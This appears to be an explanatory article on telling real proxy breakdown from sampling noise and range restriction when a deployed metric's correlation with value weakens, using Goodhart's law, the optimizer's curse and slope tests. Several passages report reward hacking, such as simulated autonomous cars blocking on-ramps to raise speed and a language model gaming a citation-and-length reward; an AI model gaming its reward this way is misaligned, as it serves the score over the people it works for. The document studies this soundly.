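# Telling a real breakdown from noise when a deployed proxy's correlation with value weakens

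## What it means for a proxy to stop tracking value

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for something people care about but cannot easily measure. For example, a platform with a recommender system would like to show people things they will later be glad to have seen. Finding that out takes a survey, whereas the platform can record millions of clicks and minutes watched at no extra cost. Large platforms have therefore mostly optimised measures of "user engagement" such as click-through rate and watch time, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Similarly, when a language model is trained against the scores of a second model acting as judge, the judge's score is the proxy, and the quality that a careful expert would find in the answer is the value.

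Designers choose a proxy because it rises and falls with the value in the data they have. The worry that this will not last is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This doesn't help much in diagnosing a deployed system where the correlation between proxy and value was 0.7 last spring and is 0.5 now, or is 0.7 over all items but only 0.4 among those with the highest scores. Either pattern may mean that the proxy has failed, but either may also appear when it has not.

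El-Mhamdi and Hoang write M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the value, and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between them. In an engagement score, ξ includes both the effect of an outrageous headline and ordinary prediction error. They treat optimisation as selection, which means ranking all the candidates by M and keeping the top share α. The candidates can be videos, research papers, strategic plans or settings of a neural network's weights. This model leaves out how a system achieves its high scores, but it does capture stronger optimisation, which means a smaller α and selected candidates with higher scores.

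### An invented recommender

In this invented example, a recommender ranks items by predicted engagement, the proxy M. The value G of an item is the rating a user gives it in a survey. Each rating is one label, meaning one measurement of value for a single case. Both M and G are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a score of 2 is two standard deviations above average. They are also jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud around a straight line. Their correlation in a random sample of items is 0.7.

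Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely a set of points fits a straight line. Two other quantities are more useful for judging a proxy. The conditional mean, E[G|M], is the average value of items that share a proxy score. In the example it equals 0.7 × M, so items with a score of 1 have an average rating of 0.7, and items with a score of 2 average 1.4. The residual variance is the spread of value among items that share a score. Here it is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 at every score, a standard deviation of about 0.71, so roughly two thirds of the items scoring 2 have ratings between 0.7 and 2.1.

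For a ranking system to work, mean value must keep rising with the proxy score. While it does, choosing higher-scoring items yields better items on average, however widely their values scatter. The correlation changes with how steeply mean value rises, how widely values scatter around the mean, and the range of scores in the sample.

The discrepancy ξ in this example is negatively correlated with value. Because proxy and value have the same spread, ξ has variance 0.6 and a covariance of −0.3 with G, so items that users rate highly tend to have proxy scores below their ratings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their results that the discrepancy is independent of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption, and their formula for the normal case covers the recommender. Under that formula, items with proxy scores above a high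 threshold m have an average value close to (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.6 − 0.6) × m, or 0.7m, the same slope as before.

### Garrabrant's taxonomy

Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines each one and gives a simple model of it.

- Regressional failure is the unavoidable kind. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the discrepancy, so the winners' value is predictably less impressive than their scores.
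- Extremal failure occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design tolerance will mislead anyone who uses it to predict storm damage, though it served well in ordinary weather.
- Causal failure follows from an intervention that moves the proxy and leaves the value alone, as when a teacher alters the marks instead of teaching the pupils.
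- Adversarial failure needs another party with different goals. In the (possibly legendary) case of colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites the division as a way to separate benign drift in a proxy from optimisation that targets the gap between proxy and value.

Regressional and extremal failure require only selection, so they are the first to consider when a system simply ranks items and shows the top ones. Causal and adversarial failure matter later, as other possible causes once there is a real change to explain. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It argues that extremal failure is harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation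 scales up. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, value equals the proxy plus one constant up to some score *a*, and the proxy plus a different constant above *a*, so the second constant cannot be estimated from data gathered entirely below *a*.

### Explanations that compete

The taxonomy sorts causes of failure, but an analyst who sees a correlation weaken may be looking at a case where nothing has failed. The weakening has four possible explanations.

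Sampling noise is often the correct explanation for a weaker correlation. Labels are expensive, so correlations are usually estimated from small samples. With a random sample of 100 labels, a true correlation of 0.7 produces estimates between about 0.58 and 0.79 95% of the time. A drop from 0.75 one month to 0.62 the next could therefore be due to chance.

Selection can lower the correlation between proxy and value even when their relationship is fixed and chance plays no part. Cases that all have high scores differ little in score, and the scatter in value is large compared with those differences (statisticians call this range restriction). Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for jointly normal quantities, the correlation above a threshold shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, whatever the covariance between value and discrepancy. They call this case "benign" because the average value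 keeps rising. In the invented recommender, value still rises with the score at the same rate, so optimisation remains useful even as the top-end correlation tends to zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimisation in that regime as useless, which is correct for some distributions but not for this one.

In a tail breakdown, the conditional mean of value itself levels off or falls once the proxy score passes some point. This is how the taxonomy's extremal failure appears in data, and it makes selecting for scores beyond that point useless or harmful.

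The remaining explanation is a break in time, meaning that the distribution of value at a given proxy score differs before and after some date. The cause may have nothing to do with optimisation. The population may have changed because the service opened in a new country, where people click on the same items but rate them differently. Or the measuring instrument may have changed because someone reworded the survey from "Did you enjoy this?" to "Was this worth your time?" After such a change, items with a proxy score of 2 might have an average measured value of 0.9 instead of 1.4, even though the items themselves are no worse.

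Here, "regime change" covers both a tail breakdown and a break in time, but not noise or selection under a fixed relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant use "change in regime" more narrowly, for a relationship that differs between regions of the proxy. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a service may expand abroad and start ranking more aggressively in the same quarter, with only 100 labels a month to separate the two effects.

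### A curve can be bent without moving

A proxy that fails in the tail may have done so from the start, rather than working at first and then breaking. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simplest theorem, value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and larger ones steadily rarer. The mean value at a given proxy score rises until the score reaches 1, then stays flat. This happens because the exponential distribution is memoryless, so once the score is past anything value alone could produce, a higher score is evidence only of a larger discrepancy.

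Suppose, for illustration, that the average discrepancy is 0.2. Items scoring 0.5 then have an average value of about 0.34, while items scoring 1, 2 or 3 all have an average value of 0.81. In a random sample, about a fifth of the items score above 1, and the correlation between score and value is 0.82. If the system becomes more selective, so that 90% of the items it shows score above 1, and the make-up of the items on each side of 1 stays the same, the correlation among the shown items drops to about 0.44. The relationship between score and value hasn't changed, but most of the shown items now fall on the flat part of the curve. Someone who plots the correlation by month will see a decline that looks like decay.

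Meanwhile, average value has risen from 0.50 to 0.77. So in this case, the falling correlation accompanies both a real bend in the relationship between proxy and value and a real improvement in average value. But even stronger selection will add almost no further value.

Selecting harder on a proxy can also erase the gains from moderate selection, not just stop adding to them, even when the underlying distributions don't change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the error is independent of value and heavy-tailed enough relative to it (extreme errors are far more common than extreme values), the expected value of cases above a proxy threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises.

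Language models trained against a learned reward seem to follow such curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the data used to fit the reward model, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a general account in which strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. The score was already poorly related to value in those regions, but nobody had collected labels from them.

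### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this dependence on coverage into a definition of reward hacking. In its reinforcement learning setting, a base policy (a rule for choosing actions) represents ordinary behaviour. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

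One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. The true objective is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised for speed alone, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to a median of about −57,400 over five runs. Human drivers hardly ever block an on-ramp, so the original correlation gave almost no information about what would happen if cars did.

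Under this definition, failure depends on the value obtained, so a fall in correlation alone does not count. The system that moved 90% of its items onto the plateau was not reward hacking, because its users were better off than they would have been with a random selection.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that the correlation constrains nothing in situations the reference policy never reaches. Within that policy's range, both papers prove lower bounds on the true reward, which weaken as the new policy departs further from it. These bounds can be loose. Suppose the reference policy for the invented recommender displays items at random and the new policy displays the top-scoring tenth. The bound of Liu and colleagues then allows the top tenth to have an average value half a standard deviation below that of a random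 item. In the worst case, average value rises steeply with score through the lower nine tenths and drops by almost three standard deviations at the threshold, yet the correlation over a random sample is still 0.7. The assumption of joint normality rules out this case in the running example, but an analyst of a real system cannot take that assumption for granted.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

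The right response depends on why the correlation weakened. Noise calls for more labels, while selection under a fixed relationship calls only for lower expectations. A tail breakdown is a reason to cap the score or select less aggressively. A break in time may require refitting the proxy to value, or only checking whether the survey's wording changed.

Operators who act on a false alarm discard a proxy that works. Suppose the recommender's operators see a weak correlation among the top items, conclude that high scores have become meaningless, and stop favouring any score above 1. They replace items with an average rating of 1.4 with items that average 0.7, and they will have trouble noticing the loss because the correlation they were watching can recover as the range of displayed scores widens again.

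A team that misses a real breakdown keeps relying on a harmful proxy, and routine monitoring may not reveal the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes this problem in language models trained on human preferences. The usual dashboard shows the proxy reward and the model's distance from its starting point, but quality can fall even while the reward rises and the distance stays within bounds. Only a separate evaluation against something closer to value reveals the decline, and according to the paper, production teams often omit that evaluation or run it only at the end.

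Watching the correlation directly has its own problems. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length, and tracked the rolling correlation between that reward and correctness. They treated a value near 1 as healthy and a drift towards 0 as a warning. In their single training run, the correlation hovered around 0 and the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. The proxy was clearly bad, but the correctness score stayed flat because a wrong answer lost a point and a missing one scored zero, so guessing and not answering both averaged about zero. Their threshold also wouldn't transfer to a better proxy. The invented recommender has a correlation of 0.7 when everything is in order, so an alarm set for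 values near 1 would go off on the first day.

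## What an unchanged relationship predicts among the top scorers

A correlation of 0.4 among the highest-scoring cases is hard to interpret without knowing what correlation to expect if nothing has changed. Risk managers in finance faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they worried about "correlation breakdown", in which two prices seemed to move together to a different degree in turbulent markets than in calm ones. This could make a hedge fail when it was most needed. *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations* (Boyer, Gibson and Loretan, 1997) showed that data with a constant correlation produce the same pattern when an analyst splits them by the size of the values.

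### Correlation inside a slice

If a proxy M and a value G are jointly normal and standardised, with correlation ρ (rho) over all cases, then G = ρM + v, where v is the part of value that the proxy does not predict. It has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ², and it is independent of M. When only the cases in some range of M are kept, such as the top tenth, the remaining scores have variance s. The correlation inside this slice follows in three steps.

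1. The covariance of M and G inside the slice is ρs. The ρM part contributes ρ times the variance of the scores, and v contributes nothing because it is independent of them.
2. The variance of G inside the slice is ρ²s + (1 − ρ²). A narrower range of scores shrinks the ρ²s term and leaves the rest as it was.
3. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which comes to ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/s).

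When s equals 1, the formula gives ρ. As s shrinks, the correlation shrinks but keeps its sign, so range restriction alone cannot turn a positive correlation negative. The slope does not change, because it is the covariance divided by the variance of the scores, or ρs/s = ρ. The derivation does not require a normal distribution. It works whenever mean value rises linearly with the score and the scatter around that line is independent of the score.

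Boyer and colleagues tabulate the result for each tenth of the scores. The 0.70 column below applies the same formula to the invented recommender.

| Tenth of the scores | Variance of scores within it | Overall correlation 0.50 | Overall correlation 0.70 | Overall correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.169 | 0.231 | 0.37 | 0.781 |
| Next to top | 0.016 | 0.073 | 0.12 | 0.358 |
| Either of the middle two | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.07 | 0.217 |

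Even for an excellent proxy, a correlation of 0.95 in the whole sample drops to 0.781 in the top tenth and 0.217 in the middle. The middle figures are the lowest because, on a bell curve, those cases fall within a very narrow range of scores. An analyst would think the proxy works best at the top after comparing the top tenth with the middle, but would think it breaks there after comparing the top tenth with the whole sample.

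If the proxy's relationship with value is unchanged, the correlation in the recommender is about 0.37 in the top 10%, 0.29 in the top 1% and 0.25 in the top 0.1%. So a correlation of 0.7 over all items and 0.4 among the top tenth is roughly what we should expect from an intact proxy.

Sampling only the extremes can also raise a correlation. If the recommender's operators label only the top 5% and bottom 5% of items, the scores in the sample vary more than usual and the formula gives a correlation of 0.90. If they switch to auditing only the top 10%, the correlation drops to 0.37, even though users rate every item as before.

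### The exchange-rate check

Boyer and colleagues applied the theorem to daily changes in the German and Japanese exchange rates against the dollar from 1991 to 1998, which had an overall correlation of 0.504. They sorted the days into tenths by the size and direction of the German change. The correlation was 0.285 in the top tenth, 0.322 in the bottom tenth and close to zero in the middle. They also simulated normal data with the same overall correlation to find the range that would contain 90% of results for each tenth. Only the third tenth from the bottom fell outside its range, at 0.198 against an upper limit of 0.168, and chance alone would produce an average of one miss in ten ranges.

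In months when the German rate was volatile, the correlation was slightly above the simulated range for two of their nine definitions of "volatile". They concluded only that splitting the sample could not show whether the correlation had changed, and they accepted other evidence that correlations change over time.

Boyer and colleagues advise starting with a model that allows for a break, estimating its parameters from all the data, and only then asking whether the parameters differ between regimes. For the recommender, that would mean fitting value against score over all labelled items and letting the slope and scatter change above some score or after some date. They add that the choice of model must not rest on already knowing which one fits the data best. An analyst who picks the cut-off score after seeing where the plot looks flat reintroduces the bias the model was supposed to remove.

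### Why the winners fall short

Items in the recommender's top 1% have an average score of 2.67 and an average rating of 1.87, both in standard deviations above the mean. In the top 10%, the averages are 1.75 and 1.23, so the gap is about 0.5 rather than 0.80. Both gaps are regression to the mean, the effect behind regressional failure, because selecting for high scores also selects for items whose scores exceed their ratings. The slope is still 0.7, so the shortfall is always 30% of the average score and grows as the system becomes more selective. A team that plots predicted minus actual value by month will see the gap widen after any tightening of the ranking.

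Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, all of it error. The shortfall shrinks as the true values move apart, because the option with the highest estimate is more often the best one, but it shrinks slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, reported that a simulation error had led them to understate the shortfall. At a separation of 1 between the true values, the expected shortfall is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed.

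The same arithmetic applies to automated systems that generate candidate changes to themselves and adopt whichever one measures best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the overstatement as (1 − h²) times the winner's measured lead over the average candidate, where h² corresponds to the recommender's slope of 0.7. The overstatement also includes another term, which averages zero if the system scores its candidates on fresh data. Accepting only changes that appear to help adds more bias. If a change does harm of size e and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the change will sometimes pass the test. When it does, the measurement overstates its effect by about 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half e.

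A top scorer can disappoint without regression to the mean. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the winner's curse as optimisation exploiting a model's prediction errors, and treats it as an instance of regression to the mean. But *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a winner's curse with no noise. The true outcome rises to a peak as the treatment increases, then falls to zero at the far end of the range. The fitted model misses the drop and recommends the far end. If the peak is nine tenths of the way along, the model predicts 95% of the best achievable outcome, but the true outcome there is zero. The usual safeguards against noise, random treatments in the historical data and separate samples for fitting and evaluation, did not prevent this error.

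The size of a shortfall is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one. An average rating near 1.87 in the recommender's top 1% fits an unchanged relationship, but a well-measured average of 1.2 would not.

### The tails of the discrepancy

These predictions assume that mean value follows a straight line. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the correlation within the top share α under other distributions, assuming the discrepancy is independent of value. They found that it depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

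When the value and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation among the top fraction α goes to zero extremely slowly as α shrinks. For small α it is roughly proportional to 1/√(ln(1/α)), so the recommender's correlation falls only from 0.29 in the top 1% to 0.25 in the top 0.1%.

In the model with a uniformly distributed value and an exponential discrepancy, mean value stops rising past a threshold score, and the correlation above that threshold is exactly zero. The threshold printed in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem uses the wrong variance for a uniform distribution. With the correct variance, 1/12, a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.7 crosses the threshold at the top 28% of scores, where the average value is 0.74, compared with 0.50 for a random case. Among the top 10% of scores, the correlation is 0 in this model and 0.37 in the recommender, even though both have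 the same overall correlation.

A power-law discrepancy, in which very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve, can make the correlation among top scorers negative. To clear a high threshold m, a case with value g needs a discrepancy of at least m − g, and under a power law the average overshoot is proportional to that minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the average overshoot as (m − g)/(β − 2), where β describes how fast the tail thins out. With β = 4 and a threshold of 3, the cases that clear the threshold have an average score of 4.5 if their value is 0 and 4 if their value is 1. The lower-value cases needed bigger errors to clear the threshold, so they overshot it further and scored higher on average. In this model the correlation among the selected cases can get as low as about −0.5. As the threshold rises, their average value first increases, then drops sharply, and ends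 up back at the average for unselected cases.

If value also has a power-law tail, the correlation among the top scorers depends on whether value or the discrepancy has the heavier tail. If value does, the correlation approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, so the proxy gets better. If the discrepancy does, the correlation eventually turns negative, though possibly only under very strict selection. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical example, this happened at about the top one in four million.

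They also report a simulation with a log-normal discrepancy in which average value rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The second rise cannot last, because a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that covers a bounded value with an independent log-normal error implies that average value must eventually return to where it started.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the heavier-tailed cases that selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share the rule allows is about the top 49%. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For any correlation below about 0.71 the limit exceeds 100%, so under the rule the invented recommender should not be used for selection at all. But the recommender's top 1% average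 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and even in the exponential model with the same correlation, selection is beneficial down to the top 28%. The rule is a warning for people who know nothing about the tails of their discrepancy, so breaking it is not evidence that a proxy has failed.

### Benign, weak and strong cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi use separate definitions for what happens to the correlation and to value, both in the limit as the threshold on the proxy rises.

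| Case | Correlation above the threshold | Average value above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to its minimum |

The recommender falls under the benign case, which is why a vanishing correlation is no proof that a proxy has failed.

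El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" and "strong" differently from the later definitions. They call a case strong when the correlation among the top scores is negative. Their power-law example is strong in that sense but only weak under the later definitions, because average value returns to 0.5 and never approaches its minimum of 0.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example that is strong in their sense. Value follows an exponential distribution, and the discrepancy tends to be larger for cases with lower value. Selecting for high scores therefore selects nearly worthless cases with large discrepancies, and average value goes to zero as the threshold rises. Average value falls faster here when the tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts it to a quarter with a tail parameter of 3, and to a sixteenth with a parameter of 5. We can conclude little from how heavy the tail is without also knowing how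 the discrepancy depends on value.

Dependence between value and discrepancy complicates even the normal case. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that a positive covariance between the two raises the correlation at the top but lowers average value above a given score. Changing the recommender's covariance from −0.3 to +0.3, with both variances unchanged, would lower the slope from 0.7 to 0.59. But it would also spread the scores more widely, so the top 1% would have higher scores and their average value would rise from 1.87 to 2.34. Which of two proxies ranks higher can therefore depend on whether they are compared at the same raw score or at the same selectivity.

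### Where regressional ends and extremal begins

Heavy-tailed error can make average value level off or fall as proxy scores rise, even when the error is pure noise and the joint distribution of proxy and value never changes. Regression to the mean is therefore not always less harmful than a real breakdown among the top scorers.

Suppose that value follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy measures it perfectly, except that a fault adds 5 points to one item in every thousand, regardless of the item's value. Over all items the correlation is 0.99. Items scoring above 2 have an average value of 2.27, so the proxy appears to work very well. But items scoring above 4 average only 0.43, because items truly worth more than 4 are so rare that about 96% of those scoring above 4 are there through the fault.

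All the faults in this example have the same size, so average value would recover at still higher scores, where a faulty item must have real value too. With a heavy-tailed error, faults can be ever larger, so average value can stay low, as in the theorem from *Catastrophic Goodhart*. That theorem requires the error to be independent of value and subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Extreme values must also be rarer than extreme errors by more than a linear factor. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, average value grows without limit as the score rises.

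Kwa and Thomas published the proof as *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The label "regressional" makes sense because the proxy is value plus independent noise, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional failure. But Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of extremal failure fits the items scoring above 4 just as well. Extending a line fitted to ordinary items gives an average value above 4 for these items, but their actual average is 0.43. Which label applies depends on whether failures are classified by how the error arises or by what happens to the curve. Either way, this is a tail breakdown, because mean value stops rising with the score.

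*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that selecting for value plus independent error never leaves average value below that of a random case. For any given error, a case is selected only if its value exceeds some minimum, which can only raise the average. We can test this with labels. If the recommender's top 1% had lower average ratings than random items, by more than sampling noise could explain, independent error could not be the whole explanation, however heavy its tail.

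A top slice that beats random items may still have errors that depend on value. A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a case where value is standard normal and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 for items whose value lies between −1 and 1. All other items have no error, so the proxy is unbiased at every level of value and exact for the best items. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre items with large errors, and the average value of the selected items stays bounded however high the threshold. The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because items near the top of the mediocre range clear a high threshold most easily. If all items had the same error distribution, average value would grow without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has mean zero and the same variance at every level of value, but heavier tails for lower-value items. Average value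 then falls without limit as selection tightens.

A flat or falling curve can therefore come from independent heavy-tailed noise, from errors concentrated on worse cases, or from a proxy that measures something else among the top scorers. A plot of mean value against score looks much the same in all three cases, and more labels of the same kind would make the plot more precise without identifying the cause.

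*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and so the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal is unknown. This is a fair objection to predicting the curve beyond the scores at which anyone has measured value, but it is weaker where labels exist, since a survey can sample value without a formula for it. If mean value is still rising at the highest scores the recommender displays, shifting its selection towards those scores still increases value, whatever caused any bend in the curve, provided that the shift draws on the same population of items and does not change how they get their scores.

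## Testing for a real bend at the top of the scale

Among high-scoring cases, the slope of value on the proxy is a better test than the correlation, because selecting cases by their proxy scores doesn't change the slope if the relationship is a straight line. An analyst can therefore compare the slope at the top with the slope lower down, without working out how much the selection should have lowered the correlation.

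*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) describes a simulated selection test whose scores had a correlation of 0.60 with later performance. Keeping only the top half of the scores lowered the correlation to 0.398 but did not change the fitted line.

Random errors in the labels also lower the correlation without changing the slope. If users rate items too high as often as too low at every score, the ratings scatter more widely around the line but do not tilt it.

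### Comparing one slice with another

The analyst fixes the boundaries of the slices before looking at any labels, then labels about the same number of cases in each, because a simple random sample would put only about a tenth of the labels in the top tenth. The analyst then fits a separate line within each slice and compares the slopes, and also compares the average value in the top slice with the average predicted by the line fitted below it.

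For the invented recommender, a sensible split is between the bottom nine tenths of items and the top tenth, which starts at a score of 1.28. Here is what the top tenth would look like under four different relationships.

| Above a score of 1.28 | Slope | Average value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Mean value rises half as fast | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.20 |
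| Mean value levels off | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean value drops by 0.5, then rises as before | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

If the slope halves in the top slice of scores, higher scores still come with more value, so this is not a tail breakdown, but selecting more strictly gains only half as much. If value drops suddenly at the slice's boundary, the slope and correlation within the slice stay the same, so the drop shows up only in the slice's average value.

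Comparing averages is less useful for detecting a gentle bend, because it depends on extending the line fitted to the lower scores. With 240 labels in the lower nine tenths, the extended line has a standard error of about 0.12 at the top tenth's average score. A drop of 0.5 would stand out, but the shortfall of 0.17 from a halved slope would not.

### How many labels the comparison needs

Suppose the recommender's operators have enough old labels to know that the slope is 0.7 at lower scores, and they want to test whether it differs in the top slice. The number of labels n they need from that slice depends on the residual variance σ² around the line, the variance s of the scores in the slice, and the size Δ of the change in slope they want to detect.

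1. The estimated slope has a standard error of √(σ²/(n × s)). A narrow slice gives a less certain slope because its scores hardly differ.
2. A two-sided 5% test reports a change when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.7. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (80% power), the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total.
3. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives n = 7.85 × σ²/(s × Δ²).

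In the top tenth of scores, the residual variance σ² is 0.51, and the variance of the scores, s, is 0.169 by Boyer and colleagues' formula for the variance inside a slice. Detecting a slope that has fallen to zero takes 7.85 × 0.51/(0.169 × 0.49), or about 50 labels. Detecting a halved slope takes four times as many, because the change is half as large. In the top 1%, s is only 0.097, so both tests need more labels.

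| Slice and change in slope | Labels needed in the slice | With noisy labels | Labels needed under simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10%, falls to 0 | 50 | 145 | 500 |
| Top 10%, halves | 195 | 570 | 1,950 |
| Top 1%, falls to 0 | 85 | 250 | 8,500 |
| Top 1%, halves | 340 | 1,000 | 34,000 |

The column for noisy labels assumes that each label contains a random error with the same variance as value itself, which raises the residual variance from 0.51 to 1.51. The last column assumes clean labels.

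Asking two people to rate each item reduces the noise, but a team with a fixed labeling budget does better to rate more items once. Detecting a halved slope in the top tenth would take about 385 items with two labels each, or 770 labels, compared with 570 labels if each item gets one. Repeat labels make more sense when the slice has few items or the team needs to measure the noise itself.

If the operators instead choose items evenly by score from 1.28 to 3.28, the variance of the labeled scores doubles to about 0.33, and detecting a halved slope takes only about 100 clean labels. A platform with millions of items can do this even though fewer than one in a thousand score near the upper end.

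If the lower slope also has to be estimated from new labels, detecting a halved slope takes about 240 labels in each of the two slices. The lower slice needs to be wide because a narrow one has too little variation in scores. Comparing the top tenth with just the tenth below it would take about 2,250 labels in each, since the variance of scores in the lower one is only 0.016.

Too few labels can also make an intact proxy look broken. With 50 labels in the top tenth, an estimated slope of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. That interval includes both zero and 0.7, so it would be correct to report that the slope is "not significantly different from zero", but this wouldn't show that the proxy is broken.

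### Searching for the threshold

Often nobody knows in advance where a bend might be. Segmented regression estimates its position from the data by fitting one straight line up to a threshold and another beyond it. Hansen (2015) develops a version in which the two lines must meet at the threshold, in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*.

Hansen's example is the claim by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that growth slows once government debt passes some share of GDP. He used 218 years of US data and tried 601 thresholds between 10% and 70% of GDP. He fitted the best pair of lines at each one and kept the threshold with the smallest squared error. That threshold was 43.8% of GDP, with a standard error of 12.1 percentage points. The fitted growth rate rose slightly with debt below the threshold and fell above it.

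To test for a bend, Hansen compared the squared error of this fit with that of a single straight line, which gave a statistic of 5.66. If he had fixed the threshold in advance, the usual reference distribution would have given a p-value of about 0.02. But he tried 601 thresholds, any of which could have fit a bend to random scatter, and ordinary tests allow for only one. A bootstrap corrects for this by repeating the analysis on artificial data.

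1. Fit a single straight line and keep the residuals, the distances of the points from the line.
2. Multiply each residual by a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. This makes an artificial data set with no bend but a similar pattern of noise.
3. Run the entire threshold search on the artificial data and record the statistic.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The corrected p-value is the share of artificial statistics at least as large as the real one.

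The corrected p-value was 0.15, so the test did not reject a straight line. This is weak evidence that no bend exists, because in Hansen's simulations, his test at the 10% level detected a bend of about the estimated size only 72% of the time.

Medical researchers make the same mistake when they divide patients at whichever value of a measurement best separates good outcomes from bad. Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, looked for the best cutpoint in a measure of tumour cell division among 109 breast cancer patients. The best split had a p-value of 0.007. They then shuffled the measurements among the patients 100 times, which removes any real relationship, and searched again each time. They found a "significant" cutpoint in 44 of the 100 shuffles.

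Their correction needs only the smallest p-value, converted to a normal score z, and the share ε of patients at each end whom the search leaves out:

corrected p = φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z

φ is the height of the normal curve. For the tumour data, z is about 2.70 and ε is 0.1, which gives a p-value of 0.123 instead of 0.007. The correction reduced false alarms in the shuffled data from 44 to 5. It applies to a difference between two groups, so an analyst comparing slopes needs a bootstrap like Hansen's.

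Searching for a threshold also exaggerates the size of the effect. In simulations with no effect, Holländer and colleagues found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the effect at the chosen threshold contained the true value only about 60% of the time. The simplest protection is to find the threshold in one batch of labels and test it in a fresh batch.

Segmented regression also assumes that the line is straight on each side of the threshold. If mean value rises along a gentle curve, the test may correctly reject a single straight line but still report a threshold where there is none. Assuming that the two lines meet barely improves the power. It reduces the number of labels needed to detect a halved slope by only about 1% when the threshold is known and the labels are split equally between the recommender's top tenth and lower nine tenths.

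### Testing for a reversal

A halved slope may be tolerable, but if value falls as scores rise, selecting for even higher scores does harm. Researchers often test for this by fitting a quadratic curve and checking whether it turns downwards. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, showed by simulation that this test can indicate a reversal even when value always rises with the score. The journal version, *Two Lines*, reports that the false alarm rate can reach 100%, for example when the true curve is logarithmic.

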